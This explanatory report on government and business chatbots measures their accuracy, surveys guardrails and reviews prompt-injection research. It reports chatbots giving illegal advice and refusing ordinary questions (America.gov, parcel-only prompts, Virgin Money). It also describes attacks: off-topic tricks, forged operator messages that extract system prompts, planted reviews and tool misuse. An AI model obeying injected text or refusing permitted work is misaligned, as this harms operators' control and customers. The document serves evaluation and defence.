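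Positive user feedback fell from 88% to 65%, while accuracy held steady or improved. The office's explanation is that the third trial covered more complex subjects. An operator that relied on user ratings would have concluded that its chatbot was getting worse. Users can judge whether an answer is clear and convenient, but they often ask because they don't know the rules, so they may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

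English and French answers were almost equally accurate in the third trial, at 96.9% and 96.1%. This gap is much smaller than the one between English and Spanish in the election study by de la Fuente and colleagues, perhaps because Canada publishes its official guidance in both languages. In the second trial, evaluators scored 94 answers in 22 other languages and found a similar spread of scores. With about four answers per language, though, they could have missed poor performance in several of them.

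The office reports that the chatbot accurately answered all the public's questions about the November 2025 federal budget, but it doesn't report how many questions there were. A perfect score means little without that number, because a chatbot that is right 86% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly.

The evaluators also found mistakes in the government's own web pages, including outdated instructions for submitting forms. Evaluators who only compared the chatbot's answers with those pages would miss such mistakes. Departments have begun to correct pages because of the trials' findings.

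### GOV.UK Chat's rise from 76% to 90%

Britain tested GOV.UK Chat on a larger scale. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web pilot, and 641 people asked another 2,670 in a four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest.

Subject-matter experts and automated tools judged the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the 10% that failed addressed only part of the question, so not all of them were false, but leaving out a deadline or an exception can be just as harmful as a false statement.

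The team scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app. In samples that large, chance would shift the result by about two or three points, so it can't explain the 14-point rise. The Government Digital Service attributes the rise to its data scientists and better language models. It doesn't say how much of the scoring was automated, or how often the automated scores matched the experts'. That match rate would be useful to know because an automated judge may miss the same errors as the model it is judging.

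An accuracy score should be reported alongside how often the chatbot answers, because an operator can raise accuracy by having the chatbot decline every difficult question. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they phrased their question. The developers then had the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous.

GOV.UK Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. The Government Digital Service doesn't publish the earlier rate, so the effect of the clarifying questions is unknown. These questions help only if people respond, and some users in the Canadian trials apparently didn't scroll far enough to see them.

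If the 90% applies to the questions GOV.UK Chat answers, the two rates can be combined:

$$0.88\times0.90\approx0.79$$

For every 100 questions within its scope, the chatbot would give about 79 fully accurate answers and 9 flawed ones, and would leave 12 unanswered. Under the answer-or-abstain rule, whether this is good enough depends on the subject.

These rates come from the pilots, before GOV.UK Chat opened to all app users. Pilot volunteers may ask different questions from the general public. If the pilot rates held for the 15,000 questions asked in the first weeks after launch, and all of those questions were within the chatbot's scope, about 1,300 answers were flawed.

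The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat does better on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no figures. The auditors found the opposite with the old Charlie. The comparison matters because many people will ask a consumer assistant instead of looking for an official chatbot. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, put over 22,000 prompts about UK public services to general-purpose models and found that they rarely declined to answer, like the models in the election study.

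### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that it gave businesses wrong answers about the law, including that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash. Both practices are illegal in the city.

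It also said that landlords didn't have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, though the city bans this kind of discrimination. Ten members of The Markup's staff asked that question separately, and all ten got the same wrong answer.

The reporters were looking for failures, so their work doesn't show what share of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The ten wrong answers were all to one question, so they don't show how well it answered others, but they do show that the error was not a rare accident. A landlord who asked again to make sure would probably have got the same answer.

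A business owner would have had little reason to doubt these answers, which came from the city and described practices that are legal in many other places. The errors also affected people who never used the chatbot, such as waiters whose employers kept part of their tips.

The mayor, Eric Adams, defended the chatbot as a pilot that the city would improve, and it stayed online with warnings about its accuracy. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and announced that he would shut it down to save money.

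A specialist in employment or housing law could have found these errors in an afternoon before the launch. Random samples of users' questions are the right way to estimate an error rate, but they can miss a dangerous error on a subject few people ask about. An operator should therefore also list the questions on which a wrong answer would do serious harm, and test the chatbot on all of them.

### Why the percentages don't form a league table

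The assessments of AI Answers (96.7%), GOV.UK Chat (90%) and the old Charlie (33%) differed in almost every respect, so these percentages are not a reliable way to rank the three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Where the questions came from | Who judged the answers | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, older version | Auditors | Auditors | Accurate answers | 2 of 6 |
| Charlie, with a language model | Tests before release | The operator | Accurate answers | About 90% |
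| IRS collection chatbot | Inspectors | Inspectors | Menu responses needing improvement | 29 across 206 routes |
| IRS collection chatbot | Inspectors | Inspectors | Typed terms that failed | 44 of 53 |
| AI Answers, third trial | Users | Government staff, with some software | Answers without errors | 96.7% |
| GOV.UK Chat | Mainly users in pilots | Experts and software | Answers that met every content standard | 90% |
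| MyCity | Reporters | Reporters | Examples of illegal advice | No rate |

Changing the definition of a correct answer can shift a chatbot's score by more than the gap between most of these chatbots. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions. It answers 75 correctly and in full, 10 correctly but incompletely, and 5 wrongly, and it declines the other 10. If incomplete answers count as accurate, it scores 94% on the 90 questions it answered (85 of 90). If they don't, it scores 83% (75 of 90). If the operator instead measures the share of all 100 questions that got a full and correct answer, the score is 75%.

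AI Answers and GOV.UK Chat may differ in this way. The Canadian office counts many imperfect answers as accurate, while the British team fails an answer that misses any standard. AI Answers' 80.5% for golden answers might be more comparable to GOV.UK Chat's 90%, but the two measures aren't identical, and the British team may overlook faults that the Canadian office penalises.

The error rate also depends on how hard the questions are. Auditors tend to pick questions that test knowledge of the rules, whereas real users ask many easy ones. In the second Canadian trial, 12% of the questions were about AI Answers itself, and in 2024 the old Charlie had nearly 180,000 interactions that the tax agency classed as "chit chat". A chatbot can answer such questions correctly without any information about tax.

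Operators also have an interest in good results, and all the figures of 90% or more come from them. The figures may still be accurate, and the Canadian and British teams both published unflattering details, such as the 66% share of golden answers. But outsiders can't check the scoring without seeing the questions, answers and marks. The most useful comparison would put the same questions to several chatbots and have independent experts mark the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. This would only work for subjects that all the chatbots cover, so it would suit tax chatbots within one country better than chatbots from Canada and Britain.

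The figures are more useful for tracking one chatbot over time than for comparing different chatbots, provided the operator keeps the test the same. GOV.UK Chat's 14-point gain is better evidence that it improved than any gap between it and AI Answers is that one outperforms the other.

### Human advisers make mistakes too

The Canadian audit also measured the accuracy of the tax agency's telephone staff. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls and asked general questions that didn't concern a particular taxpayer's account. Staff gave accurate answers to 17% of the questions about individual taxes, 56% of those about benefits and 54% of those about business taxes. The answers were also often incomplete. Only 31% of the answers about business taxes were complete.

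The agency objected that 167 calls was a small sample. If the calls were spread evenly across the three areas, the 95% interval for the 17% figure would run from roughly 8% to 30%, so the result would be poor even at the top of that range. The choice of questions may have lowered the figure, though. When the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reviewed recordings of ordinary calls, it found that 50% of the answers to general questions about individual taxes were accurate. That figure is also uncertain, because the auditors reviewed 51 calls in each area and only about a fifth of all calls are general, so it is based on perhaps ten calls.

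The old Charlie's score of two out of six doesn't show whether the chatbot did better or worse than the staff. Its interval, from 4% to 78%, includes all three results from the test calls. It is also unclear from the audit whether Charlie and the staff were given the same questions.

Staff did much better when they could look at the caller's account. In the recorded calls, their answers to account-specific questions were accurate 93% of the time for individual taxes, 98% for benefits and 71% for business taxes. Such questions make up about 80% of the agency's calls, and Charlie couldn't answer them. Even a perfect chatbot would therefore replace only a minority of calls if it had no access to accounts.

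For general questions, a chatbot that is 90% accurate would clearly improve on the staff the auditors reached, and nobody would have to wait half an hour. But the chatbot's 90% figure comes from the agency's own tests, and the audit gives a reason to be careful with those. The auditors re-marked a sample of calls that the agency's evaluators had already marked. The evaluators had rated 100% of the business calls as accurate and complete, while the auditors found that 90% were accurate and only 50% were complete.

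The sample included only 51 evaluations across all three areas, all of people rather than chatbots. But the same agency produced both sets of marks, and an evaluator who overlooks a missing exception in a phone call could also overlook it in a chatbot's answer. An operator that wants to compare a chatbot with its staff should first have the same independent experts mark both on the same questions and by the same standard.

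## Can a chatbot be kept polite and on its subject?

A chatbot can usually be kept polite and on its subject, as long as nobody tries hard to make it misbehave. The four main kinds of guardrail are word lists, trained classifiers, instructions in the system prompt, and a second model that checks the finished answer. All of them sometimes let harmful text through and sometimes block harmless text. Making a guardrail stricter usually means that it lets through less harmful text but blocks more harmless text.

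### Word lists

The software compares each message with a list of banned words and refuses to continue if it finds one. This takes almost no computing, and staff can see exactly why the software blocked a message.

A word filter misses harmful text that contains none of its listed words. "I hope your family is on the next train that crashes" contains no swear word, and neither did the insults that residents of Zigong and Guichi received. The list also covers only the languages its compilers thought of, so a Korean insult got through in the 2019 tests.

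Harmless text can contain a banned string of letters by accident. A crude filter would block questions about trains to Scunthorpe or Penistone, two towns in northern England. In January 2025 David Birch, a commentator on financial technology, typed the word "virgin" when asking a Virgin Money chatbot whether he could merge two ISAs, a British type of tax-free savings account. The chatbot told him not to "use words like that" and threatened to end the chat, according to *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025).

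The chatbot had apparently objected to the bank's own name. Virgin Money said the cause was more than a rule about a single word, but didn't explain further. The bank removed the chatbot, one of its older ones. Its newer chatbot, Redi, did not make the same mistake. Anyone at the bank could probably have found the fault by asking a few ordinary questions that included the bank's name.

### Trained classifiers

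A classifier learns from thousands of messages that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit those labels as well as possible. It then scores each new message, and the operator chooses a threshold above which to block messages. A good classifier can learn that "kill" is harmless in "How do I kill my direct debit?"

A filter for abusive language can miss contempt in polite words, such as "How brave of them to let someone like you work with the public." It may also block a passenger's complaint that a guard called her a stupid cow, because the complaint contains the insult.

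Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 message in 1,000 is abusive, and that the classifier catches 95% of abusive messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are abusive and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of flagged messages that are abusive is therefore

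$$\frac{95}{95+999}\approx 0.087,$$

or about 9 in 100. The other 91 come from customers who did nothing wrong.

Catching every abusive message would raise this share only to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. False alarms matter more here, especially since a missed insult does little harm if the chatbot answers it politely. Asking a flagged customer to reword the message also makes more sense than ending the chat.

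A supplier's test results can hide this problem. If half the messages in the test were abusive, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. An operator should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary customer messages.

### Instructions in the system prompt

If the chatbot uses a language model, the operator can instruct it, for example, not to swear and to discuss only parcels. The model can apply these instructions to cases that nobody listed in advance. But nothing guarantees that it will follow them, because it receives them as text in the same input as the user's messages.

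In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to find a parcel using the delivery company DPD's chatbot. It couldn't help him or connect him to a person, so he asked it for a joke and then a poem. It wrote a poem about a useless chatbot named DPD and also called the company "the worst delivery firm in the world". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*, reports that the chatbot said it wasn't allowed to swear, then swore when Beauchamp asked it to.

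That reply suggests that the system prompt banned swearing, although language models sometimes describe rules they were never given. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot. It didn't say what the update had changed, so the update may have disabled another guardrail. A filter that blocked replies containing listed swear words would have stopped the swearing but not the poem, which contained no rude words.

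Instructions can also make a model refuse harmless questions. A model told to discuss only parcels might refuse to say whether snow has closed the local depot. The operator can't look up which questions the model will refuse, and the model may answer a question once and refuse it the next time.

### A second model that checks the answer

The fourth guardrail sends the draft answer to another language model, or to the same model in a separate request, with a list of things the answer must not contain. Because it checks the answer itself, it can catch a bad one whether it resulted from a trick or an accident. Such a check would probably have stopped both the swearing and the poem at DPD.

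GOV.UK Chat checks both the question and the answer. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, part of the developers' documentation, one request has a language model check whether the question is a jailbreak attempt, meaning an attempt to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate reply, and return a pass or a fail. Another request has a language model check the draft answer against numbered rules on matters such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric. If the draft breaks any rules, the model returns "True" with their numbers, which the software converts into the rules' names. The full configuration is in a private repository, which makes it harder for attackers to study and for outsiders to assess.

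The developers used a single request for all the rules instead of a separate request for each. *Output guardrails*, a record of the decision, explains that they did this partly to meet the deadline for the first live pilot. The single request was accurate in their tests, and it was cheaper and faster than several requests.

Speed is still a problem because the check needs the complete answer. GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to reply. The Government Digital Service is considering showing users the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would have to redesign some of the guardrails first. Otherwise, users could read a forbidden sentence before the check found it.

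A second model that checks a chatbot's answers can let a harmful one through if it has the same gaps in knowledge as the chatbot. New York's MyCity chatbot told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips. A checker looking for illegal advice would have caught this only if it knew the city's rules or had them in its input. A checker can also block a good answer. For example, a poor one might mistake an explanation of the penalty for driving without insurance for advice on how to break the law.

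### What 508 blocked attempts can prove

The two GOV.UK Chat pilots included 508 jailbreak attempts, and the Government Digital Service says its guardrails stopped all of them. A perfect record doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. Suppose each attempt has the same probability $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

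$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 508 attempts it gives $3/508$, or about 0.6%, so the record is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 170.

The true bound could be higher, because the attempts may not have been independent. If 50 people had each repeated one trick about ten times, the evidence would be closer to 50 trials than to 508, and the bound would be about 6%. The Government Digital Service also doesn't say how it identified the attempts. If it counted only the messages that its own jailbreak checker had flagged, the total would exclude any attempt the checker missed, so a perfect score would be unsurprising. People could help rule this out by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

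The rule also applies only to future attempts like those in the pilots. A skilled attacker studies each refusal, changes the wording and borrows methods that have worked on other models. Even an attacker who learned nothing and had a 0.6% chance on each try would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries. After one success, the attacker can reuse or publish the wording, which makes the next attempt far more likely to work.

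Skilled testers have often beaten the safeguards built into models. Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed) found five unnamed models "highly vulnerable" to jailbreaks, according to TechRadar's *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to*. That result is old, but jailbreaks are still a problem. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison discussed a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that had prompted a response from the US government. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic classed it as potentially narrow and said that nobody had found a universal one. The Government Digital Service calls jailbreaking an ongoing risk.

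### China's pass marks for filters

Chinese standards set numerical limits on how often a chatbot may answer questions it should refuse and how often it may refuse questions it should answer. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which lists 31 safety risks and requires providers to check what users type in every conversation. Providers need a library of at least 10,000 keywords and two sets of test questions, one that the service should refuse and one that it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

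A national standard followed in 2025. Two of its tests, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, require that at least 90% of a service's answers to 1,000 questions be acceptable and that it refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that call for refusal. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the firm says it becomes binding in practice when regulators cite it in their enforcement measures. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, says the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a railway's chatbot may not be a priority for regulators.

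Limiting wrongful refusals is a good idea, because a service could otherwise pass by refusing nearly everything. But a wrongful refusal rate of 5% would be poor on ordinary customer questions. If 1 question in 1,000 called for refusal, a service that only just met both limits would correctly refuse 95 questions in every 100,000 and wrongly refuse 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would be justified. The rate of wrongful refusals should be much lower in practice, since the test questions deal with sensitive subjects and most customers ask about refunds or timetables.

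The Chinese rules also cover political content, including how a service may answer questions about the country's political system and history. Because the authorities decide which answers count as harmful, a filter can meet its targets and still block accurate information.

### America.gov and political questions

America.gov tells users that it doesn't provide political commentary, but on its first day, in September 2026, it contradicted several of President Trump's claims. It answered that official sources showed no widespread fraud that had changed the result of the 2020 election, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

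Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the site's chatbot began refusing political questions during the launch event, including whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felony charges.

The next day, different users got different replies. At about 9:15 a.m., the chatbot refused to tell the journalist Lotz who had won the 2020 election or where Barack Obama was born, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). It told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. In Florida, the reply depended on how the user phrased the question. By late afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz again. That day it also rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

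None of this shows who or what caused the changes. The headline on Weissert's article attributes them to the White House, but The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, did not immediately respond to Lotz's request for information about the guardrails.

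David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested some innocent explanations to Lotz. A factual question about an election may be so close to the point where the model refuses questions as too political that chance decides whether it answers. The site uses two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which may handle such questions differently. It can also store an answer for up to two hours and give it to later users. If it stored a chance refusal, everyone who typed the same question during that time could have received the same refusal. Storage alone can't explain why the answers differed overnight, though, since anything stored on the first afternoon would have expired by morning.

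Someone may also have tightened the instructions on purpose. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the variation could be chance but that the guardrails might also be steering answers towards the president's views. A deliberate change fits the sudden refusals during the launch event, but it fits the answers about inflation and the return of the election answers less well, unless the change was narrow and soon reversed. The government could settle the matter by publishing a dated record of changes to the system prompt and guardrails.

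Whatever the cause, the chatbot was wrong to refuse by its own standard, because an election result is official information. A rule against political commentary is reasonable for a government chatbot, but its writers should test it on factual questions about politics.

The chatbot also recited a strange poem when users typed "play Minecraft". The poem was a rewrite of the text at the end of that video game, with a "constituent" in place of the player. It was probably a deliberate joke stored as a fixed reply, rather than a guardrail failure like DPD's. A language model normally varies its output, but everyone Gizmodo asked to try the prompt got exactly the same words, according to Pearl (2026), in *Trump's New America.gov Chatbot Seems to Drop Acid*.

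That could also explain why, according to *The US government's new AI chatbot* (Dent, 2026), the chatbot later denied writing the poem. If separate software supplied the poem without adding it to the conversation history, the model would have had no record of it. Nobody has said publicly who put the poem in the chat.

### Who pays for off-topic answers

Off-topic answers can embarrass an operator. They also cost money, because the operator pays the model provider for the text the model reads and writes. In *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, Brejlová describes how Chema Alonso, a Spanish security specialist at the internet company Cloudflare, got an off-topic answer from a comics website's chatbot. When he asked for help with programming, it refused. He then asked whether it could help him choose a comic and, if so, to write code in the programming language COBOL that would draw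 a cat, and it wrote the code.

Alonso said the trick works fairly often. He also showed how someone could connect other software to such a chatbot and offer its capacity to other people. He used the altered chatbot to obtain a biscuit recipe, a short science-fiction story and more code, none of them related to comics.

A few curious visitors add little to the operator's bill. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each reply costs one cent and customers ask 2,000 questions a day, which comes to $20. A visitor who asks for a poem adds a cent, but a program that sends 20 requests a minute, day and night, adds 28,800 replies and $288 a day. A small shop might notice only when the bill arrives, or when its quota runs out and the chatbot stops working for customers.

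Stricter instructions about the subject save less money than might be expected, because the model still has to process each off-topic request and generate a refusal. If a refusal cost half as much as an answer, the program in this example would still cost the shop $144 a day. Limiting how many messages each visitor can send would control the bill better, and it would work even when the chatbot failed to detect that a request was off-topic.

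## Can text written by outsiders make a chatbot break its operator's rules?

Text written by outsiders can make a chatbot break its operator's rules if the chatbot uses a language model, because the model bases its answers partly on that text. In tests, this technique, called prompt injection, works anywhere from almost never to every time, depending on the model, the attack and the software around the model.

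### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a kettle. The software fetches the kettle's product page, including the reviews, and combines it with the system prompt and the customer's question into one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Labels mark which tokens came from the shop, the customer or a retrieved page, but they are part of the same sequence, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. A sentence in a review that is worded like an order can therefore affect the answer much as a line in the system prompt would.

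*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls labels, delimiters and written warnings useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that no defence inside such a model can guarantee the separation. Part of their argument concerns a detector that looks at the model's internal representation of a piece of text and guesses whether the operator or an outsider wrote it. If both sources are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach is

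$$P_{\text{error}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{TV}).$$

The total variation (TV) distance between the representations of the operator's text and outsiders' text is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. At a distance of 0.98, even the best possible detector would be wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is obvious for single words, because "refund" starts out as the same list of numbers whoever typed it. The model then adjusts those numbers to the context, and Pant and colleagues assume without proof that some overlap remains. Their conclusion also rules out only a guarantee. It gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply if ordinary software outside the model decides whether to allow an action such as a refund.

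### Why the cure for database injection doesn't work here

Web developers have faced a similar problem. Many websites build database commands in a language called SQL and insert whatever the visitor typed, such as a name. On a carelessly built site, a visitor could type something that the database executed as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they fix the command in advance and send the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command.

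David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, warns developers not to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so a developer can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token. If a recruitment system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a request for approval, the model has no separate channel for treating the CV only as data.

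David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that other people can trick into using its powers. On this view, the operator should limit the damage a tricked model can do, and should not use a language model where it can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves, because developers are now adding language models to most applications in the same way.

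An attack on an unprotected database normally works every time, but the same injected text may work on a model once in ten tries or once in a thousand. Training can greatly reduce that rate, so the comparison with databases can make the problem sound more hopeless than it is.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Model providers now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The provider's own rules come first, then the operator's, then the user's, and text from tools and retrieved documents comes last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ideal as a model that starts with every possible response and narrows the set with each instruction in order of rank, ignoring any instruction that would leave no response. If a shop forbids its chatbot to reveal a staff discount code, the chatbot should still follow a customer's request to answer in French,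 but it should ignore a request for the code because no response could satisfy both that request and the ban.

Researchers at OpenAI trained a small model, GPT-5 Mini, on simple rules such as never printing a certain PIN. Another model kept inventing messages to make GPT-5 Mini break the rules, and a short program checked each reply. The researchers also added harmless requests that only looked forbidden, to discourage needless refusals.

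They then paid 127 people to attack the model and to adjust their approach after each failure, with a bounty for success.

| Version | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which an attack succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check on replies | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training clearly helped, but people who could keep trying still got through in more than a tenth of their tasks, even though the trained model had scored 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of injection attacks. The two tests used different tasks, so their results can't be compared precisely. Still, a supplier's perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a chatbot will resist someone who keeps trying.

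Larger models have since done better against indirect injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from July 2026. Attackers succeeded on a single attempt 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, and within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, another version of the same model, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the test to the security firm Gray Swan and reports that Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic published these results about its own model, and the tests weren't designed around customer service, but a twentyfold difference between models is large enough to matter when an operator chooses one.

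The figures also contain a warning about repeated attempts. If each of 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one would succeed

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 38\%$$

of the time, almost twice the observed 20%. The likely explanation is that the model resists some attacks nearly always and gives in to others again and again.

### Website plugins that defeat the ranking

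A model can rank instructions by source only if the software labels the sources correctly, and many of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined don't label them correctly. Eight of the plugins accept an unchecked conversation history, and these were on about 8,000 websites. A visitor to one of these sites can forge messages from the chatbot and, with seven of the eight plugins, from the operator. Kaya and colleagues found that forging messages made attackers 3 to 8 times as successful at eliciting behaviour the operator didn't intend.

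Many of the chatbots in the spot check didn't work, so the number that anyone could have attacked was probably closer to 5,000 than 8,000.

The researchers tested the flaw on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin, asking each chatbot to disclose its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged message from the operator on 56%, and a forged message from the chatbot on 55%. At least one of the two forgeries worked on 73% of the sites. The templates behind most of these prompts were hardly secret, but the jump from 1% shows how much the model's protection depended on messages being labelled with their true sender.

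To find out which precautions help, the researchers built a copy of a shop that sells water bottles, using 35 real product pages. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ten times in each setup, with three system prompts based on those they had found on live sites. The loose prompt described a cheerful sales agent. The strict one banned tasks unrelated to that role, and the strictest also explicitly banned writing code. The attacker tried to obtain the system prompt, get the chatbot to write code, and make a tool that notifies staff send an outsider's link to the whole company.

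| Attacker's aim | Message arrives as | Loose prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt that also bans coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the system prompt | Visitor's message | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Obtain the system prompt | Forged chatbot message | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| Get code written | Visitor's message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Get code written | Forged chatbot message | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Misuse the notification tool | Visitor's message | 37% | 38% | 37% |
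| Misuse the notification tool | Forged chatbot message | 48% | 67% | 71% |

Strict prompts worked very well against the first two aims as long as the visitor's message carried the right label. They did not protect the tool, and the forged messages succeeded more often under strict prompts than under the loose one. Kaya and colleagues conclude that each tool's instructions need their own protection, which the plugins didn't provide. An owner who had tightened the chatbot's general rules might wrongly assume that they also covered its tools.

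The 37% average comes almost entirely from four of the 11 models. With the loose prompt and an ordinary visitor's message, three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool in all ten runs each, while the other seven models did so once in 70 runs. Repeated runs on the same model nearly always gave the same result, so they add little information and the sample is effectively 11 models. Providers have since released newer models, but a better model doesn't fix the plugin's failure to check who wrote a message.

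### Customer reviews as instructions

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from the operator's website into the chatbot, without separating the shop's descriptions from what customers wrote. Seven of them present the copied text to the model as system instructions, which rank near the top of the model's instruction hierarchy. Only one puts it at the bottom, which matches how the model was trained.

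Kaya and colleagues checked how many online shops already exposed their chatbots to text written by outsiders. They randomly chose 100 shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops what customers had said, and 13 answered with details from reviews.

A result of 13 out of 100 is consistent with a true share of about 7% to 21% among shops using this plugin. The share could also be higher, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots declined to discuss customers. The researchers didn't look for malicious reviews, so the result measures exposure rather than attacks.

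Researchers tested an attack by planting a malicious review in their copy of the bottle shop. The review was written to make the chatbot search the web for a rival brand and show customers the links when they asked an ordinary question about the product. When the software added the page's text to the system prompt, the attack succeeded in 41% of runs with the loose prompt and 35% with the strict one. When the software labelled the same text as tool output, the rates were 13% and 6%. Correct labelling therefore protected the shop much better than strict wording, but the plugin's supplier controls the labelling, and most owners can change only the wording.

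When the review's text ended up in the system prompt, some of the more capable models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4) followed it far more often than small models such as GPT-4o mini, which never did. Kaya and colleagues think this is because the stronger models were better at following whatever the system prompt contained.

A forged history affects only the attacker's own conversation, but a planted review stays on the page and can reach every customer who asks about the product. The owner would struggle to trace the review, because most of the plugins don't record in the owner's control panel which retrieved text the model received.

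### What the researchers proposed and what suppliers did

Kaya and colleagues built two inexpensive defences for plugins. The first finds the parts of a web page that hold customers' text. Reviews usually sit in their own containers in the page's code, so the program groups text by container and uses a language model to identify groups that look like comments, usernames or ratings. The site's owner can then exclude those groups from what the chatbot reads. In a test on three pages from each of ten shops, the program found the right containers with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page. It would not help a shop that wants its chatbot to summarise reviews.

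The second defence has a language model rewrite the instructions for each tool so that they explicitly forbid outsiders to change how the chatbot uses it. When the experiments were repeated with the same attacks, this lowered the attacks' success by 40–75%. Somebody who knew about the new wording might find a way around it.

Ordinary web security can fully prevent forged histories, so they need neither defence. The plugin can keep the conversation on its own server, or attach a digital signature to each genuine message and reject any without one. In October 2024 the researchers reported the flaw to the suppliers of all eight plugins, and four replied within three days. The most popular plugin, used by about half the exposed sites, moved the history to its server by December. The second most popular began logging a warning about forged messages but still accepted them, because some customers'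 set-ups needed to change the history.

The researchers also warned these two suppliers about planted reviews, but neither had acted when the study appeared in November 2025. A supplier can store the history on its server without the customer noticing, but separating reviews from product descriptions takes ongoing work and may make the chatbot less useful.

### Customers who want an undeserved refund

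The attacker may also be an ordinary customer who wants a refund. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages, ten for each of ten kinds of service, in which customers demand things they aren't entitled to. Some customers claim to be a manager, some hide the request in code or break it into harmless-looking pieces, and others tell the chatbot to forget its rules. Five models each replied once to every message. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored the replies from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

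| Model | Success rate, adjusted for service and judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
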